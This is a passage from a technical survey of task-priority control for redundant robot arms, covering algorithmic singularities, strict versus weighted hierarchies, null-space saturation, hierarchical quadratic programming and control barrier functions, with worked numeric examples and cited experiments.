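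Kim and colleagues object that plain projection leaves an error in the second task unless the tasks are perpendicular (J₂J₁⁺ = 0). When the angle between the tasks is 30 degrees, projection removes three quarters of the requested motion, even though both tasks are easily feasible together. Feedback can recover a fixed target, but slowly, because the error in the second task decays at a rate of K sin² a instead of K, where a is the angle between the tasks. With K at 10 per second and the angle fixed at 6 degrees, an error takes about nine seconds to shrink to 37% of its size, instead of a tenth of a second. If the target is moving, the robot may never catch up.

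Flacco and De Luca's controller reverses the order of the calculation, starting with the least important task and ending with the most important one. In the example, task 2 alone gives a joint velocity of (0.995, 0.105), and the nearest velocity that keeps task 1 at rest is (0, 0.105). Because this correction comes last, a singularity in a lower task can't distort the top one. This bare version gives the same command as plain projection. The full method adds projections designed to preserve as much of each lower task as the ranking allows, and they tested it in simulations and on a seven-joint KUKA arm. Reversing the order doesn't remove the conflict, because doing all of task 2 at 6 degrees would still take a joint speed of 9.57.

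Second-order methods limit the size of the command differently, by accounting for the task's curvature. The standard formula treats the task as a linear function of the joint angles, however far the joints turn. Curvature matters most near a singularity. For example, if a one-metre link points 0.1 radians above the horizontal, its tip is 0.995 metres horizontally from the shoulder, and a target of 1.1 metres is out of reach.

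- The straight-line model turns the link by −1.05 radians. The link swings far below the horizontal, and its reach falls to 0.58 metres.
- Damping with λ = 0.1 turns it by −0.52 radians, for a reach of 0.91 metres, which is still worse than before.
- Newton's method, which includes the curvature, turns it by −0.092 radians. The link is then almost level, and its reach is within a tenth of a millimetre of the full metre.

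Damping with λ = 0.32 would have produced the same step as Newton's method. In this example, Newton's method in effect calculates the right amount of damping from the arm's geometry. With several joints, it can also account for differences in curvature between directions, which ordinary damping ignores.

Pfeiffer, Escande and Kheddar (2018), in *Singularity Resolution in Equality and Inequality Constrained Hierarchical Task-Space Control*, applied this to ranked tasks. Their controller estimates the curvature and goes back to the straight-line model when it detects no singularity. The 2023 method calculates the second derivatives and also covers forces and torques. Its developers tested it on a humanoid robot. The 2023 method needs more computation at each step. The curvature matrix can also have negative eigenvalues, which the controller must replace with small positive ones to keep the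 problem convex. As with the other remedies, an error remains in the lower task if the two tasks can't both succeed.

### Going round the conflict

Because a conflict depends on posture, a robot can sometimes avoid it by moving differently. *Algorithmic singularities avoidance in task-priority based controller for redundant manipulators* (Marani, Kim and colleagues, 2003) describes a controller that corrects the second task as the robot moves, so that a measure of manipulability stays above a chosen minimum. One such measure is the square root of det(AAᵀ), where A = J₂N₁. In the two-joint example, this measure equals sin a, so a minimum of 0.1 would limit the command to 10.

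In Kim and colleagues' method, the controller calculates how the requested motion would change the measure. As the measure approaches its minimum, the controller removes the part of the request that would lower it further, and the arm slides along a surface on which the measure is constant. In one simulation, a three-link arm had to follow a circle that lay partly outside its reach, and the measure never fell below the minimum. With damping instead, joint speeds were about twice as high, and the arm overshot when the target came back within reach. That comparison involved one task and a kinematic singularity. Kim and colleagues also simulated two conflicting tasks, but they did not compare the results with those of a damped controller, and they left experiments on a real arm for later.

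Even when avoidance works, the robot departs from its task in postures where it could still have carried it out. The correction in the two-task version also accounts only for the change that task 2 causes in the measure. Task 1 moves the joints too, and if it carries the arm towards a conflict, changing task 2 may not be enough to prevent the conflict.

All these controllers use only the current posture, so they can also get stuck. Colomé and Torras simulated a seven-joint arm with 1,000 pairs of starting and target positions, and gave the joints' limits priority over reaching the target. Their best method found a solution within the limits 98.3% of the time. They attribute the failures to algorithmic singularities, postures where the push away from a joint limit cancels the motion towards the target, so the robot stops short. The training of a neural network can stall in a similar way when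 projection cancels every useful step. Colomé and Torras recommend using a path planner or a different starting posture.

Tian and colleagues built such a planner for the eye robot. For each target, the planner searches for several postures that reach the target and selects the one with the most freedom to move the tip, measured by the smallest singular value of J₂N₁. It then plans a route to that posture that keeps the shaft at the entry point. They tested the planner in simulation on 128 starting postures close to a conflict and 72 close to a joint limit.

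| Method | Targets reached from near a conflict | Targets reached from near a joint limit |
|---|---|---|
| At each step, move towards a well-chosen posture | 19% | 6% |
| At each step, pull joints towards the middle of their range | 77% | 62% |
| Plan a route | 100% | 99% |

The first method in the table aimed for postures selected by the same criterion as the planner's, so the robot needed a route to a good posture as well as the posture itself. The comparison somewhat favours the planner, because only the planner could make a second attempt after a failure. Tian and colleagues also ran 28 problems based on poses recorded on the physical robot, with one attempt each. Following a planned route reached 25 targets, while approaching slowly in a straight line reached 11.

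The planner works partly by taking detours, and in one case the tip first moved away from its target. Inside an eye, such a detour could bring the tip close to tissue that the planner does not yet take into account. The planner doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid conflicts along the whole route. The complete system reached 44 of 47 targets on the physical arm, but that experiment tested whether it could run in real time, not whether it could recover from conflicts.

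### Detecting a conflict

A strict hierarchy can drop a task without any outward sign. At zero degrees in the example, the standard formula commands no joint motion, which satisfies task 1 perfectly but makes no progress on task 2. For a surgical robot, the dropped task might be moving the tip to where the surgeon wants it. Pecorella, Siciliano and Ficuciello (2020), in *A Coordinate Invariant Index for Manipulability Analysis in Surgical Robotics*, therefore consider it crucial to monitor how close the robot is to a singularity and whether its tasks are feasible together.

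Engineers can check for conflict by comparing the smallest singular values of J₂ and J₂N₁. The tasks conflict if the first is well above zero and the second is close to zero. But a threshold for "close to zero" that works for one description of the joints may not work for another. In the example, measuring joint 2 in degrees instead of radians makes the singular value of J₂N₁ 57 times smaller, although the robot has not changed.

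Pecorella and colleagues remove this dependence by including the robot's inertia matrix M. In place of the usual √det(JJᵀ), their index is

w = √det(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)

When the description of the joints changes, M changes with it and the two effects cancel. In a simulation of part of a surgical stitch, with the full Jacobian, this index and an earlier one moved in opposite directions, so one indicated that the arm was gaining freedom of movement while the other indicated that it was losing it. Pecorella and colleagues suggest that their index could help detect algorithmic singularities during operation, but they did not test this and left the robot's response to a conflict for later research. In the same year, *Geometrical Interpretation and Detection of Multiple Task Conflicts* (Schettino, Fiore and colleagues, 2020) applied a coordinate-invariant index to conflicts among several tasks.

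A controller can also measure the loss directly as ẋ₂ − J₂θ̇, the speed requested in task 2 minus the speed its command achieves. With plain projection at 6 degrees, the difference is 0.99 out of a requested 1. Controllers that solve the hierarchy as an optimisation problem, such as the one by Pfeiffer and colleagues, already calculate this difference for every task, so a warning based on it would need almost no extra computation.

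This check detects a loss only after the controller has computed a command that falls short, so it gives no warning when task 2 requires no motion, however close the conflict is. Singular values can give earlier warning, but they miss other causes of failure. For example, a robot at a joint limit can have singular values well above zero and still be unable to move where it needs to. Before the eye robot starts, its controller checks the singular values of J₂N₁ and the distance to the joint limits, and plans a route if any of them looks risky. If the tip later stalls short of its target, the controller plans again from that posture.

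## How do strict and soft hierarchies compare in practice?

The eye robot could resolve some conflicts if its shaft were allowed to stray slightly from the entry point. A soft hierarchy allows such trade-offs everywhere because it minimizes the weighted total error. In theory, strict projection protects the top task better, but on real arms the advantage is often smaller, and under some conditions it disappears.

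### Priorities as weights

With two tasks, the controller picks the joint velocity that minimises

w‖J₁θ̇ − ẋ₁‖² + ‖J₂θ̇ − ẋ₂‖²

where w is the weight of task 1 relative to task 2. This is weighted least squares. With w = 1, it is the stacked pseudoinverse that Maciejewski and Klein decided against. If some joint velocity does both tasks exactly, both errors are zero and the weight makes no difference. It matters only in a conflict, where it determines how the tasks share the error.

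Suppose task 1 is to hold the hand still and task 2 is to move the same hand at a speed r. Strict priority keeps the hand's speed v at zero for any r. A soft hierarchy that gives task 1 a weight w and task 2 a weight of 1 minimizes wv² + (v − r)², so the hand moves at v = r/(w + 1). With w = 100, the hand moves at about 0.01 centimetres per second for a requested speed of 1, and at about 1 for a requested speed of 100. For a given weight, the violation is a fixed share of the requested speed, so it has no upper limit unless the requested speed has one. Keeping the hand to 0.01 centimetres per second at the higher requested speed would take a weight of about 10,000, and a still higher requested speed would need a larger weight.

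An engineer who can cap the lower task's requests can therefore use a weight to limit the violation. If no request exceeds 100 centimetres per second, a weight of 100 keeps the violation below 1. But measuring task 2's error in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its square by 100, which cancels the weight.

Very large weights come close to strict priority but cause numerical trouble. If each of five tasks has 10,000 times the weight of the next, the top weight is 10¹⁶ times the bottom one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding can erase the lowest task's term when the program adds the terms.

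Weights don't keep joint speeds low by themselves either. When the tasks of the two-joint robot were 6 degrees apart, both were still feasible together, so every weighting gives the same joint speed of 9.57 as the strict formula. Reducing it takes damping here too. With λ = 0.1, the results for a unit request in task 2 are:

| Weight on task 1 | Joint speed | Share of task 2 achieved | Movement in task 1 (should be 0) |
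|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.42 | 67% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 4.77 | 54% | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4.97 | 52% | 0.005 |
| Strict priority | 5.00 | 52% | 0 |

At a weight of 100, the soft controller behaves almost the same as the strict one. Lowering the weight to 1 lets the controller achieve 15 percentage points more of task 2 and reduces joint speed by almost a third, but task 1 then moves at a third of the speed requested for task 2.

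### Projectors on real arms

Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer (2015) compared projectors in *An Overview of Null Space Projections for Redundant, Torque-Controlled Robots*. They simulated an arm with four joints and then ran experiments on a real arm with seven. The projectors were either successive or augmented, and they used different matrices to weight the pseudoinverse.

As the algebra predicts, successive projection did not maintain a strict hierarchy. One projector became unstable and forced an emergency stop. The top-priority task also showed centimetre-scale transient errors, although a strict hierarchy should prevent lower-priority tasks from disturbing it. On the real arm, the projectors with better theoretical properties performed only slightly better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute to errors in the robot model.

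The inertia-weighted projector can keep its advantage even when the model has the wrong mass. When the two-link arm picked up a tool missing from its model, this projector still disturbed the hand about six times less than the plain one. Real joints add effects that the inertia matrix may describe badly or not at all. Hermus, Lachner and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploiting Redundancy to Facilitate Physical Interaction* that two such effects, joint friction and motor inertia amplified by the gears, can dominate a robot's response.

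Current software lets the user choose the null-space projector. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer et al., 2025) describes torque controllers that run a thousand times a second beneath learned policies, which often send only five to ten new targets a second. The package includes a plain projector and an inertia-weighted one. According to the paper, the inertia-weighted projector should follow the main task better if the robot model is accurate enough.

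### Adding the torques without projection

Hermus and colleagues also tested leaving the projector out of the controller. They gave a seven-joint KUKA arm two sets of virtual springs and dampers. For task 1, the springs pulled the hand round a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres. For task 2, they pulled the joints towards a fixed posture, chosen to always conflict with the circle. The controller either projected the torques of task 2 into the null space of task 1 or added the two sets of torques.

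Adding spring forces together creates a soft hierarchy. The springs come to rest where their total stored energy is smallest, and each spring's energy is half its stiffness times the square of its stretch, so the stiffnesses act as weights in a least-squares problem.

Task 1 controlled the hand's position and orientation in some runs, which left one spare degree of freedom, and only its position in others, which left four. The joint springs had either a moderate stiffness, deliberately high enough to disturb the hand, or the lowest stiffness that still brought the arm back to its posture within one turn of the circle.

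| Spare degrees of freedom | Joint springs | Position error in free motion: addition compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| One | Moderate | Much larger |
| One | Low | Larger, but by far less |
| Four | Moderate | Comparable |
| Four | Low | Negligible difference |

The pattern held when the arm moved faster, at 4 seconds per turn instead of 13. It also held when a second robot confined the hand to a smaller circle, where the arm should have pressed outwards with a steady force of about 21 newtons. With one spare degree of freedom and moderate springs, simple addition sometimes made the arm press inwards instead. Inward pressure on a curved guide is destabilising, and Hermus and colleagues call it a potential safety concern.

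Projection left measurable errors too. The four weighting matrices that Hermus and colleagues tried gave results within 1.5 millimetres and 1 newton of each other, close to the limit of what the equipment could measure. The inertia matrix was no better than the plain pseudoinverse, even in the fast runs. Errors also appeared in the slow runs, where inertia hardly matters, so they suspect the geometric model is inaccurate. If the Jacobian is slightly wrong, the projector protects a slightly wrong set of motions. They suggest that simple addition may be less sensitive to such errors.

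The robot had seven joints in every run, so it had more spare degrees of freedom only when task 1 controlled fewer coordinates of the hand. Addition matched projection when task 1 left the hand's orientation uncontrolled. When task 1 controlled all six coordinates, the arm had one spare degree of freedom, and addition did worse than projection unless the joint springs were weak. To check whether the effect was specific to the KUKA arm, Hermus and colleagues simulated simple addition on a planar arm with three joints. The position error was much larger when task 1 used all three degrees of freedom than when it used two. They suspect that a robot with more postures available for the same hand position is more likely to find one that suits both sets of springs, but they did not test this explanation.

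They recommend simple addition when the task needs few of the robot's degrees of freedom, when weak joint springs are enough, when computing power is limited, or when the robot's response to contact matters more than exact position or force. Projection may be necessary when the robot has one spare degree of freedom and the joint springs are at least moderately stiff. The experiment also kept the lower task's commands small, because the hand stayed near the posture that the joint springs were pulling towards. Much larger commands would have disturbed the hand proportionally more.

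### The best case for each

Strict priority is most valuable when the lower-priority task's commands have no known bound. A learned policy may occasionally send an extreme command, and under fixed weights the disturbance to the protected task grows in proportion to that command. With an exact null-space projector, the command has no first-order effect on the protected task, however large it is. Strict priority also lets an engineer add a task at the lowest priority without retuning those above it.

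Stability is harder to establish. Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer, in *Multi-Objective Compliance Control of Redundant Manipulators*, gave the first stability proof for a strict hierarchy with any number of joints and levels. They describe the robot's motion with a separate set of velocities for each level, chosen so that no terms in the inertia matrix link one level to another. The controller then cancels the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that still link the levels, using torques that transfer no net power. The top task converges to its target, the second task converges once the top one has settled, and the same argument applies to each lower level.

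The theorem assumes that the Jacobians keep full rank, that no external forces act on the robot, and that some posture satisfies every task at once. It therefore covers tasks that interfere with each other along the way but can all eventually succeed. As stated, it does not cover lasting conflicts or postures close to an algorithmic singularity. The theorem was checked in simulation.

Soft control with virtual springs and dampers guarantees passivity, meaning that the controller can store or absorb energy but can't create it. A sum of passive controllers is also passive. Hermus and colleagues explain that passivity is an established protection against instability when a robot touches something, and that errors in the geometric model barely affect it. A null-space projector can destroy passivity because power is the product of torque and velocity, and the projector changes the torques without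 changing the velocities they act on. Designers can restore passivity by adding a mechanism that tracks the energy. Adding the controllers' torques together also requires no matrix inverse, so soft control keeps working at kinematic singularities. Passivity doesn't rank the tasks, though, and it didn't stop the arm from pressing inwards on the circular guide.

Soft priority also leaves the lower tasks some influence even when the top task uses every degree of freedom. If the top task is a preference, such as keeping a camera roughly level, a small error may be acceptable to avoid a standstill. Before using soft priority for a limit such as the entry point in a patient's eye, the engineer would have to know how much error is harmless.

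Computing time is a weaker reason than it once was to use weights instead of strict priorities. *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* describes a solver for strict hierarchies that handles whole-humanoid problems at the usual control rate. It reports that when all the tasks are equations, the solver runs ten times as fast as solvers that project level by level.

### Mixing and changing priorities

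A designer can also use both kinds of priority in one controller. *Compliant Hierarchical Control for Arbitrary Equality and Inequality Tasks* (Garofalo, 2024) keeps a strict order between levels and uses weights among the tasks within a level. For example, a humanoid could have balance alone at the top level and its two hands sharing the level below. A large command for the left hand could pull the right hand off target but could not disturb balance. Garofalo tested the controller in simulation.

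*Generalized hierarchical control* makes strictness itself adjustable. Its projector can remove the whole of a task's effect on some tasks and only part of its effect on others. With one task above another, the projector is

N(α) = I − αJ⁺J

where α runs from 0, no protection, to 1, full projection. When the arm with the brush tries to raise its first link at 0.1 radians per second, the hand leaves the wall at 6 centimetres per second if α is 0, at 0.6 if α is 0.9, and not at all if α is 1. Any value below 1 is soft priority again, since the disturbance is a fixed share of the request. In the head-on conflict over the speed of the hand, α = 0.99 lets through 1%, the same as a weight of 99.

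The generalised projector is more flexible than weights because it sets a value for each pair of tasks. With weights, if task A counts 100 times as much as B and B 100 times as much as C, then A must count 10,000 times as much as C. *Whole-body hierarchical motion and force control for humanoid robots* (Liu, Lober and Padois, 2016) applies the pairwise method to motion and contact forces, and varies the values smoothly to avoid sudden changes in priority order. In *Dynamically-consistent Generalized Hierarchical Control*, Dehio and Steil (2019) modify the method to reduce how much tasks disturb one another through the robot's inertia, which they consider a particular advantage when priorities are not strict.

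Sudden changes are a serious problem for strict hierarchies. Suppose task 1 holds the hand still, task 2 requires it to move at 10 centimetres per second, and the controller swaps their order. If the commanded speed jumps from 0 to 10 centimetres per second within one millisecond, the hand would need to accelerate at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. If the change is spread over half a second, the hand needs only 0.2 metres per second squared.

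Gradual activation gives only partial protection until it is complete. If the controller activates the brush task by raising α evenly from 0 to 1 over half a second, the brush moves another 1.5 centimetres away from the wall in that time. A safety task that switches on smoothly therefore has to start before the robot reaches the limit.

Dietrich, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2012), in *On continuous null space projections*, showed that a torque controller can activate tasks, deactivate them and cross singularities without a jump in its commands, and tested this on DLR's humanoid robot Justin. Wittmann and colleagues' controller orders tasks according to the robot's situation. It gives each task an importance between 0 and 1, and the importance of avoiding an obstacle rises towards 1 as the robot gets closer to it. The method they built on switched tasks at times fixed in advance, for instance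 after 3.2 seconds, which is of little use if a person approaches sooner. Their controller needed less than a millisecond on average for four levels, and they demonstrated it on a real robot. More recently, Yuan and Sun, in *Continuously Shaping Prioritized Jacobian Approach for Hierarchical Optimal Control*, set out to add online changes of priority to a controller that had required a fixed strict order.

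When the priority order can change online, the hierarchy is strict only at a given moment. If obstacle avoidance moves to the top only when its importance is high enough, the rule that calculates importance becomes part of the safety system. If a sensor detects a person late, obstacle avoidance will also move to the top late.

### Learning the order

In most of these controllers, an engineer sets the priority order of the tasks. *Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots* (Adami, Synodinos and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a search program to choose the order for a robot with two seven-joint arms on a mobile base. Each candidate is an ordered list of tasks, with settings for each task and a switch that turns it on or off. The program runs the candidates in simulation, compares them in pairs, keeps the better-scoring one from each pair, and creates new candidates by combining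 and randomly altering those it kept. The order is fixed once the selected list is on the robot, and each task acts in the combined null space of those above it.

The program selects the list of tasks using a weighted sum. In one experiment, the weights were 0.4 for precision, 0.5 for distance from obstacles and 0.1 for manipulability. The program put obstacle avoidance first, then reaching the target, then manipulability, and switched off a fourth task that keeps the joints away from their limits. In another experiment, precision and time each had a weight of 0.5, and distance from obstacles was not included. Obstacle avoidance still came first because the program always adds a large penalty for a collision, whatever the user has chosen.

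The robot therefore follows a strict order that a soft criterion selected. A finite penalty put safety first only because collisions happened in the simulation. If the penalty were too small, or if no obstacles stood in the way in the simulated rooms, ranking avoidance first would do little to improve the score. Requiring avoidance to come first and letting the program order the other tasks would remove this dependence on the penalty and the simulation. It would also shrink the search, although four tasks have only 24 possible orders. Finding good settings is harder, and Adami and colleagues found that these depend heavily on the chosen weights, while the order hardly changed.

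When Adami and colleagues added up to four useless tasks, such as driving in a circle, the search always switched them off or moved them to the end of the list. The learned lists then worked on the real robot without further training. When a person walked close to the robot, its base moved away instead of continuing toward its target.

The robot reacted more slowly than in simulation because the sensor readings were noisy and late. Without a route planner, it often retreated further than necessary. Only the base had distance sensors, so the arms could not avoid obstacles, whatever rank the priority list gave to avoidance. Adami and colleagues limited the base to 0.2 metres per second and kept a person ready to stop the robot. They did not compare the learned lists with hand-written ones, but the learned order resembles the one experts had chosen for similar missions.

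## How are limits such as "do not collide" given first place?

A classical null-space controller holds a quantity at an exact value, such as the distance from shoulder to hand when the brush has to stay on the wall. Most safety rules instead set a limit, such as staying at least 10 centimetres from a person or keeping each joint within its range. These one-sided constraints matter only when the robot is about to break them, and they should never prevent it from moving away from danger. A projector removes motion both toward and away from the limit, so the controller also needs a rule for when to apply it.

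### Switching a constraint on

*Integration of Reactive, Torque-Based Self-Collision Avoidance Into a Task Hierarchy* (Dietrich, Wimböck and colleagues, 2012) explains that if a robot's constraint against hitting itself is always active, it locks joints unnecessarily. For example, a seven-joint arm that controls its hand's full position and orientation has only one spare degree of freedom, and a permanent collision constraint uses it up even when the nearest body part is a metre away. The paper's humanoid robot, Justin, has 51 degrees of freedom, and its collision model checks 302 pairs of body parts.

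If the controller instead activates the constraint only when two parts come close, the projector changes abruptly and the torques jump.

The method gradually fades in the projector N(α) = I − αJ⁺J. For one pair of body parts, J describes motion along the direction of the possible collision, and α rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the parts approach each other. The lower task can still act freely in all other directions. In one test, the fade began when Justin's hands were 13 centimetres apart and finished at 5. By the formula for the fade, half of the lower task's torque in the collision direction remains at 9 centimetres, and about 16% at 7. Since the projector can't push the hands apart, a separate repulsive force does that, starting at 10 centimetres.

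The engineer sets the width of the fade according to how quickly the motors can change torque. Suppose the lower-priority task applies a torque of 10 newton metres, the hands approach at 0.3 metres per second, and the torque may change by at most 60 newton metres per second. The fade then has to cover at least 7.5 centimetres.

In the test on Justin, the right hand moved past the left one, and the projected torques never changed faster than 60 newton metres per second. When the left hand was the right hand's target, the right hand stopped short of it.

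With smooth activation, priority isn't strict until the transition is complete, which Moe and colleagues call a common drawback. They add that repulsive forces can't guarantee that the robot won't cross a boundary. For several pairs of body parts, Justin's controller also used successive projection, which Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge reduces computation but makes the priority less strict.

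### Freezing a quantity at its limit

Moe and colleagues keep priority strict and accept the jumps. Their **set-based tasks** keep a quantity within a range, for example the distance from the hand to the centre of an obstacle at 18 centimetres or more. With one such limit at top priority, the controller does the following at each step:

1. It computes the joint velocity for the ordinary tasks alone, as if there were no limit.
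2. It checks whether the quantity has reached its limit and whether this velocity would push it past.
3. If not, it sends the velocity to the robot.
4. If so, it adds a top-priority task that holds the quantity at its current value, and carries out the ordinary tasks in the null space of that task.

The check in step 2 uses the tangent cone, the set of rates of change that keep the quantity in its range. Any rate passes inside the range, but when a distance is at its minimum, only zero and positive rates pass, so the hand can always move away. The controller drops the extra task as soon as the ordinary tasks would no longer take the quantity past its limit.

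Each of the j limits is either frozen or ignored, which gives 2ʲ combinations. The controller tries them from least to most restrictive and uses the first that passes. Three limits give 8 combinations and twenty give more than a million, although many share calculations and some can never occur.

Moe and colleagues prove that a robot that starts within its top-priority limits stays within them, provided the joints move exactly as commanded. The proof relies on the last combination, which holds all the limited quantities constant at once. A limit ranked below an ordinary task has no such guarantee, because the higher-priority task can still push the quantity past its limit.

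Moe and colleagues tested the method on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The hand went around two obstacles and reached both of its waypoints. It temporarily broke a lower-priority limit that required it to point within 15 degrees of a set direction. In another test, the target path ran in and out of a permitted box, and the hand stayed inside the box throughout. The obstacle limits applied only to the hand, so the hierarchy did not keep the elbow from hitting an obstacle. They left smooth switching between combinations for future work.

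### Shifting the work to other joints

Suppose a carriage runs along a rail and carries a slide that moves in the same direction, with a tool mounted on the slide. If the carriage moves at speed u₁ and the slide moves at speed u₂ relative to the carriage, the tool moves at u₁ + u₂. The task is to move the tool at 4 centimetres per second, but u₁ may not exceed 1 and u₂ may not exceed 2.5.

The pseudoinverse splits the speed equally between the carriage and the slide, giving (2, 2), which is too fast for the carriage. Cutting the carriage's speed to 1 leaves the tool moving at 3. Slowing both parts by the same factor gives (1, 1), and the tool moves at only 2, although the slide could have gone faster.

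*Control of Redundant Robots under Hard Joint Constraints* (Flacco, De Luca and Khatib, 2015) describes a better method, **saturation in the null space**. It fixes the joint that most exceeds its limit at that limit and recomputes the others to make up the difference. Here the carriage stays at 1, so the slide would have to move at 3 for the tool to reach the full 4. The change from (2, 2) to (1, 3) is (−1, 1), which lies in the null space of the task, hence the name. But the slide's limit is 2.5 and no other joint can compensate, so the controller slows the task just enough to stay within the limits. The joints then move at (1, 2.5) and the tool at 3.5.

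In general, the command is

θ̇ = θ̇ₛ + (JW)⁺(sẋ − Jθ̇ₛ)

where θ̇ₛ holds the speeds of the joints fixed at their limits, W is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each of those joints and a 1 for every other, and s is the factor that slows the task. With several ranked tasks, the top one uses whatever joint speed it needs and the lower ones share what remains.

The method also has to stop joints before they reach the end of their range. For a joint at position q with upper limit Q, maximum speed V and maximum deceleration A, the highest permitted speed is the smallest of (Q − q)/T, V and √(2A(Q − q)), where T is the length of a control cycle. The square root is the highest speed from which the joint can still brake in time. With a deceleration of 300 degrees per second squared, a joint 6 degrees from its limit may move at up to 60 degrees per second, and at 1.5 degrees it may move at up to 30.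 This also removes one source of jumps, because the joint slows down before it reaches its limit.

Flacco and colleagues simulated a seven-joint KUKA arm tracing a hexagon three times. In the fastest version, the limits made the requested speed impossible:

| Method | Total time | Average error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each excessive joint speed to its limit | 4.87 s | 13° |
| Slow the whole motion | 7.71 s | 3.5° |
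| Minimise the error in the hand's velocity | 6.15 s | 4.6° |
| Saturation in the null space | 4.59 s | Practically 0° |

Slowing the whole motion should have preserved its direction, but that controller did not account for the joints' ranges, and the arm ran into one of its stops. With the saturation method, joint speeds could jump when the controller had to slow the task. Setting the task speed about 5 to 15% below the fastest possible removed the jumps.

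This version handles only joint limits, so it does not cover obstacles. *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots with Online Handling of Variable Generalized Hard Constraints* (Kazemipour, Khatib and colleagues, 2022) extends it to limits on points along the arm. De Luca shows an experiment in which a limit on a KUKA arm's elbow changes while the arm is moving.

### Solving one level at a time

**Hierarchical quadratic programming** can rank equations and limits in any order. *Prioritizing linear equality and inequality systems* (Kanoun, Lamiraux and colleagues, 2009) presented the idea, and *Kinematic control of redundant manipulators* (Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber, 2011) used it to generalise the task-priority framework.

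Each level gets **slack variables**, which measure by how much the robot breaks that level's limits. For a level with limits Ax ≤ b, the solver minimises

‖w‖² subject to Ax ≤ b + w

and x can be any command that the higher levels still permit. A limit that the command respects adds nothing to the total, however much room is left, so the robot loses no freedom far from an obstacle. For a level with equations, the solver minimises the squared error instead. Before moving down, it adds this level's result to the constraints. Limits that the robot can respect remain limits, and those it has to break may not get any worse.

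Applied to the carriage and slide, the order of priority changes the answer:

| Order of priority | Carriage, slide (cm/s) | Tool (cm/s) | Broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits, then the task | 1, 2.5 | 3.5 | None |
| The task, then both limits | 1.25, 2.75 | 4 | Each by 0.25 |
| Carriage limit, task, slide limit | 1, 3 | 4 | Slide by 0.5 |
| Slide limit, task, carriage limit | 1.5, 2.5 | 4 | Carriage by 0.5 |

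In the second row, the solver divides the excess equally because two violations of 0.25 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 0.5. If the tool had to move at only 3, every order would satisfy both limits and reach the full speed.

Kanoun and colleagues planned motions for the humanoid robot HRP-2, which had to reach for a ball under a table while looking at the ball. Balance and collision avoidance had the highest priority, followed by reaching, then looking. When the robot could no longer both reach and look, its gaze drifted off the ball and its hand continued to the target. When reaching and looking had equal priority, the robot got stuck before its hand reached the ball.

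*Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Escande, Mansard and Wieber, 2014) describes a similar simulation with six levels: joint limits, feet on the ground, balance, grasping a ball, keeping the ball in view, and keeping the robot's centre of mass in a band two centimetres wide. When the ball moved out of reach, the centre of mass left the band, the ball left the field of view, and the hand stopped as close to the ball as balance allowed. The solver begins each control cycle with the limits that were active in the previous one. In 97.6% of cycles, that list needed no change.

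The paper also proves that if the tasks and limits change continuously, so does the solution, except where a task loses or regains rank. When a limit starts to bind, the best command already lies on it, so adding the limit doesn't change the command. Away from singularities, this resolves Dietrich and colleagues' dilemma without a zone in which priority is soft. However, the limits must tighten gradually. If a controller permits any speed up to a boundary and none beyond it, the command still jumps at the boundary. The HRP-2 controller avoids this by making the permitted speed towards a boundary proportional to the remaining distance.

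### Control barrier functions

A **control barrier function** turns this gradual tightening into a guarantee. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a rule that the hand must stay at least 10 centimetres from an obstacle, h can be the distance minus 10. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. With γ = 2 per second, a hand 50 centimetres outside the forbidden zone may approach it at up to 100 centimetres per second. At 5 centimetres, the permitted speed is 10, and at the edge it is zero. If the hand has somehow got inside, h is negative and the condition requires it to move out. A hand that always approaches as fast as the rule permits closes the gap exponentially and never quite reaches the edge.

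A larger γ lets the robot approach faster and brake later. To follow the limit from a speed v, the robot must decelerate at γv, which is 2 metres per second squared in the example. If it can't brake that hard, the guarantee fails, so γ has to be small enough for the motors.

Usually the robot already has a controller that computes a command without accounting for the barrier. A quadratic program then finds the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition. The safety filter that replaces a learning agent's unsafe action with the nearest safe one works the same way. Choosing the nearest command works poorly when a person is holding the robot, though, because a small change in the joint torques can noticeably change the force at the handle.

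In April 2026, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, proposed a controller for such contact, for instance in rehabilitation. It begins with a set of torques that respect the joints' position, speed and torque limits and a barrier against collisions. No later step can relax these. Within that set, the controller works through three levels:

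1. It keeps the behaviour at the handle as close as possible to that of the original controller.
2. It limits the arm's kinetic energy with a barrier function. A slack variable can raise the energy limit, and the solver keeps the slack as small as possible.
3. It keeps the arm's null-space motion close to what the original controller wanted.

By default, one safety limit, the limit on energy, ranks below performance. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable because a safe energy limit is hard to determine and varies from person to person, whereas a collision can cause immediate damage.

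Tests of the controller used a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm that takes a thousand torque commands a second, with a virtual spring of stiffness 200 newtons per metre at the handle. In the first experiment, the spring's rest position suddenly moved 20 centimetres, storing 4 joules in the spring. A standard filter, with all the constraints in one program, kept the kinetic energy below its limit but changed the force at the handle. The hierarchy kept that force exactly as the original controller specified but let the energy exceed its original limit, because fixing the handle's behaviour left the arm only one spare degree of freedom for reducing its energy.

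The second experiment replaced a person's push with a simulated force that varied between −25 and 25 newtons at 0.6 cycles per second. It also tested the hierarchy with the first two levels swapped. With energy first, the arm never exceeded the energy limit, but the force at the handle changed. With the handle first, the controller preserved the force better but relaxed the energy limit. Both results held for three values of γ. These experiments measured the trade-off between energy and handling, but not how well the controller avoids collisions or how a real person would respond to it.

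### When the safety limits conflict

A robot that takes velocity commands can always satisfy all its safety limits by stopping, as long as the limits don't move and the robot starts within them. Moe and colleagues' proof uses this fact for stationary obstacles, and the speed limits in Flacco and colleagues' method always include zero. The safety limits therefore don't conflict with each other, though the robot may fail at its task.

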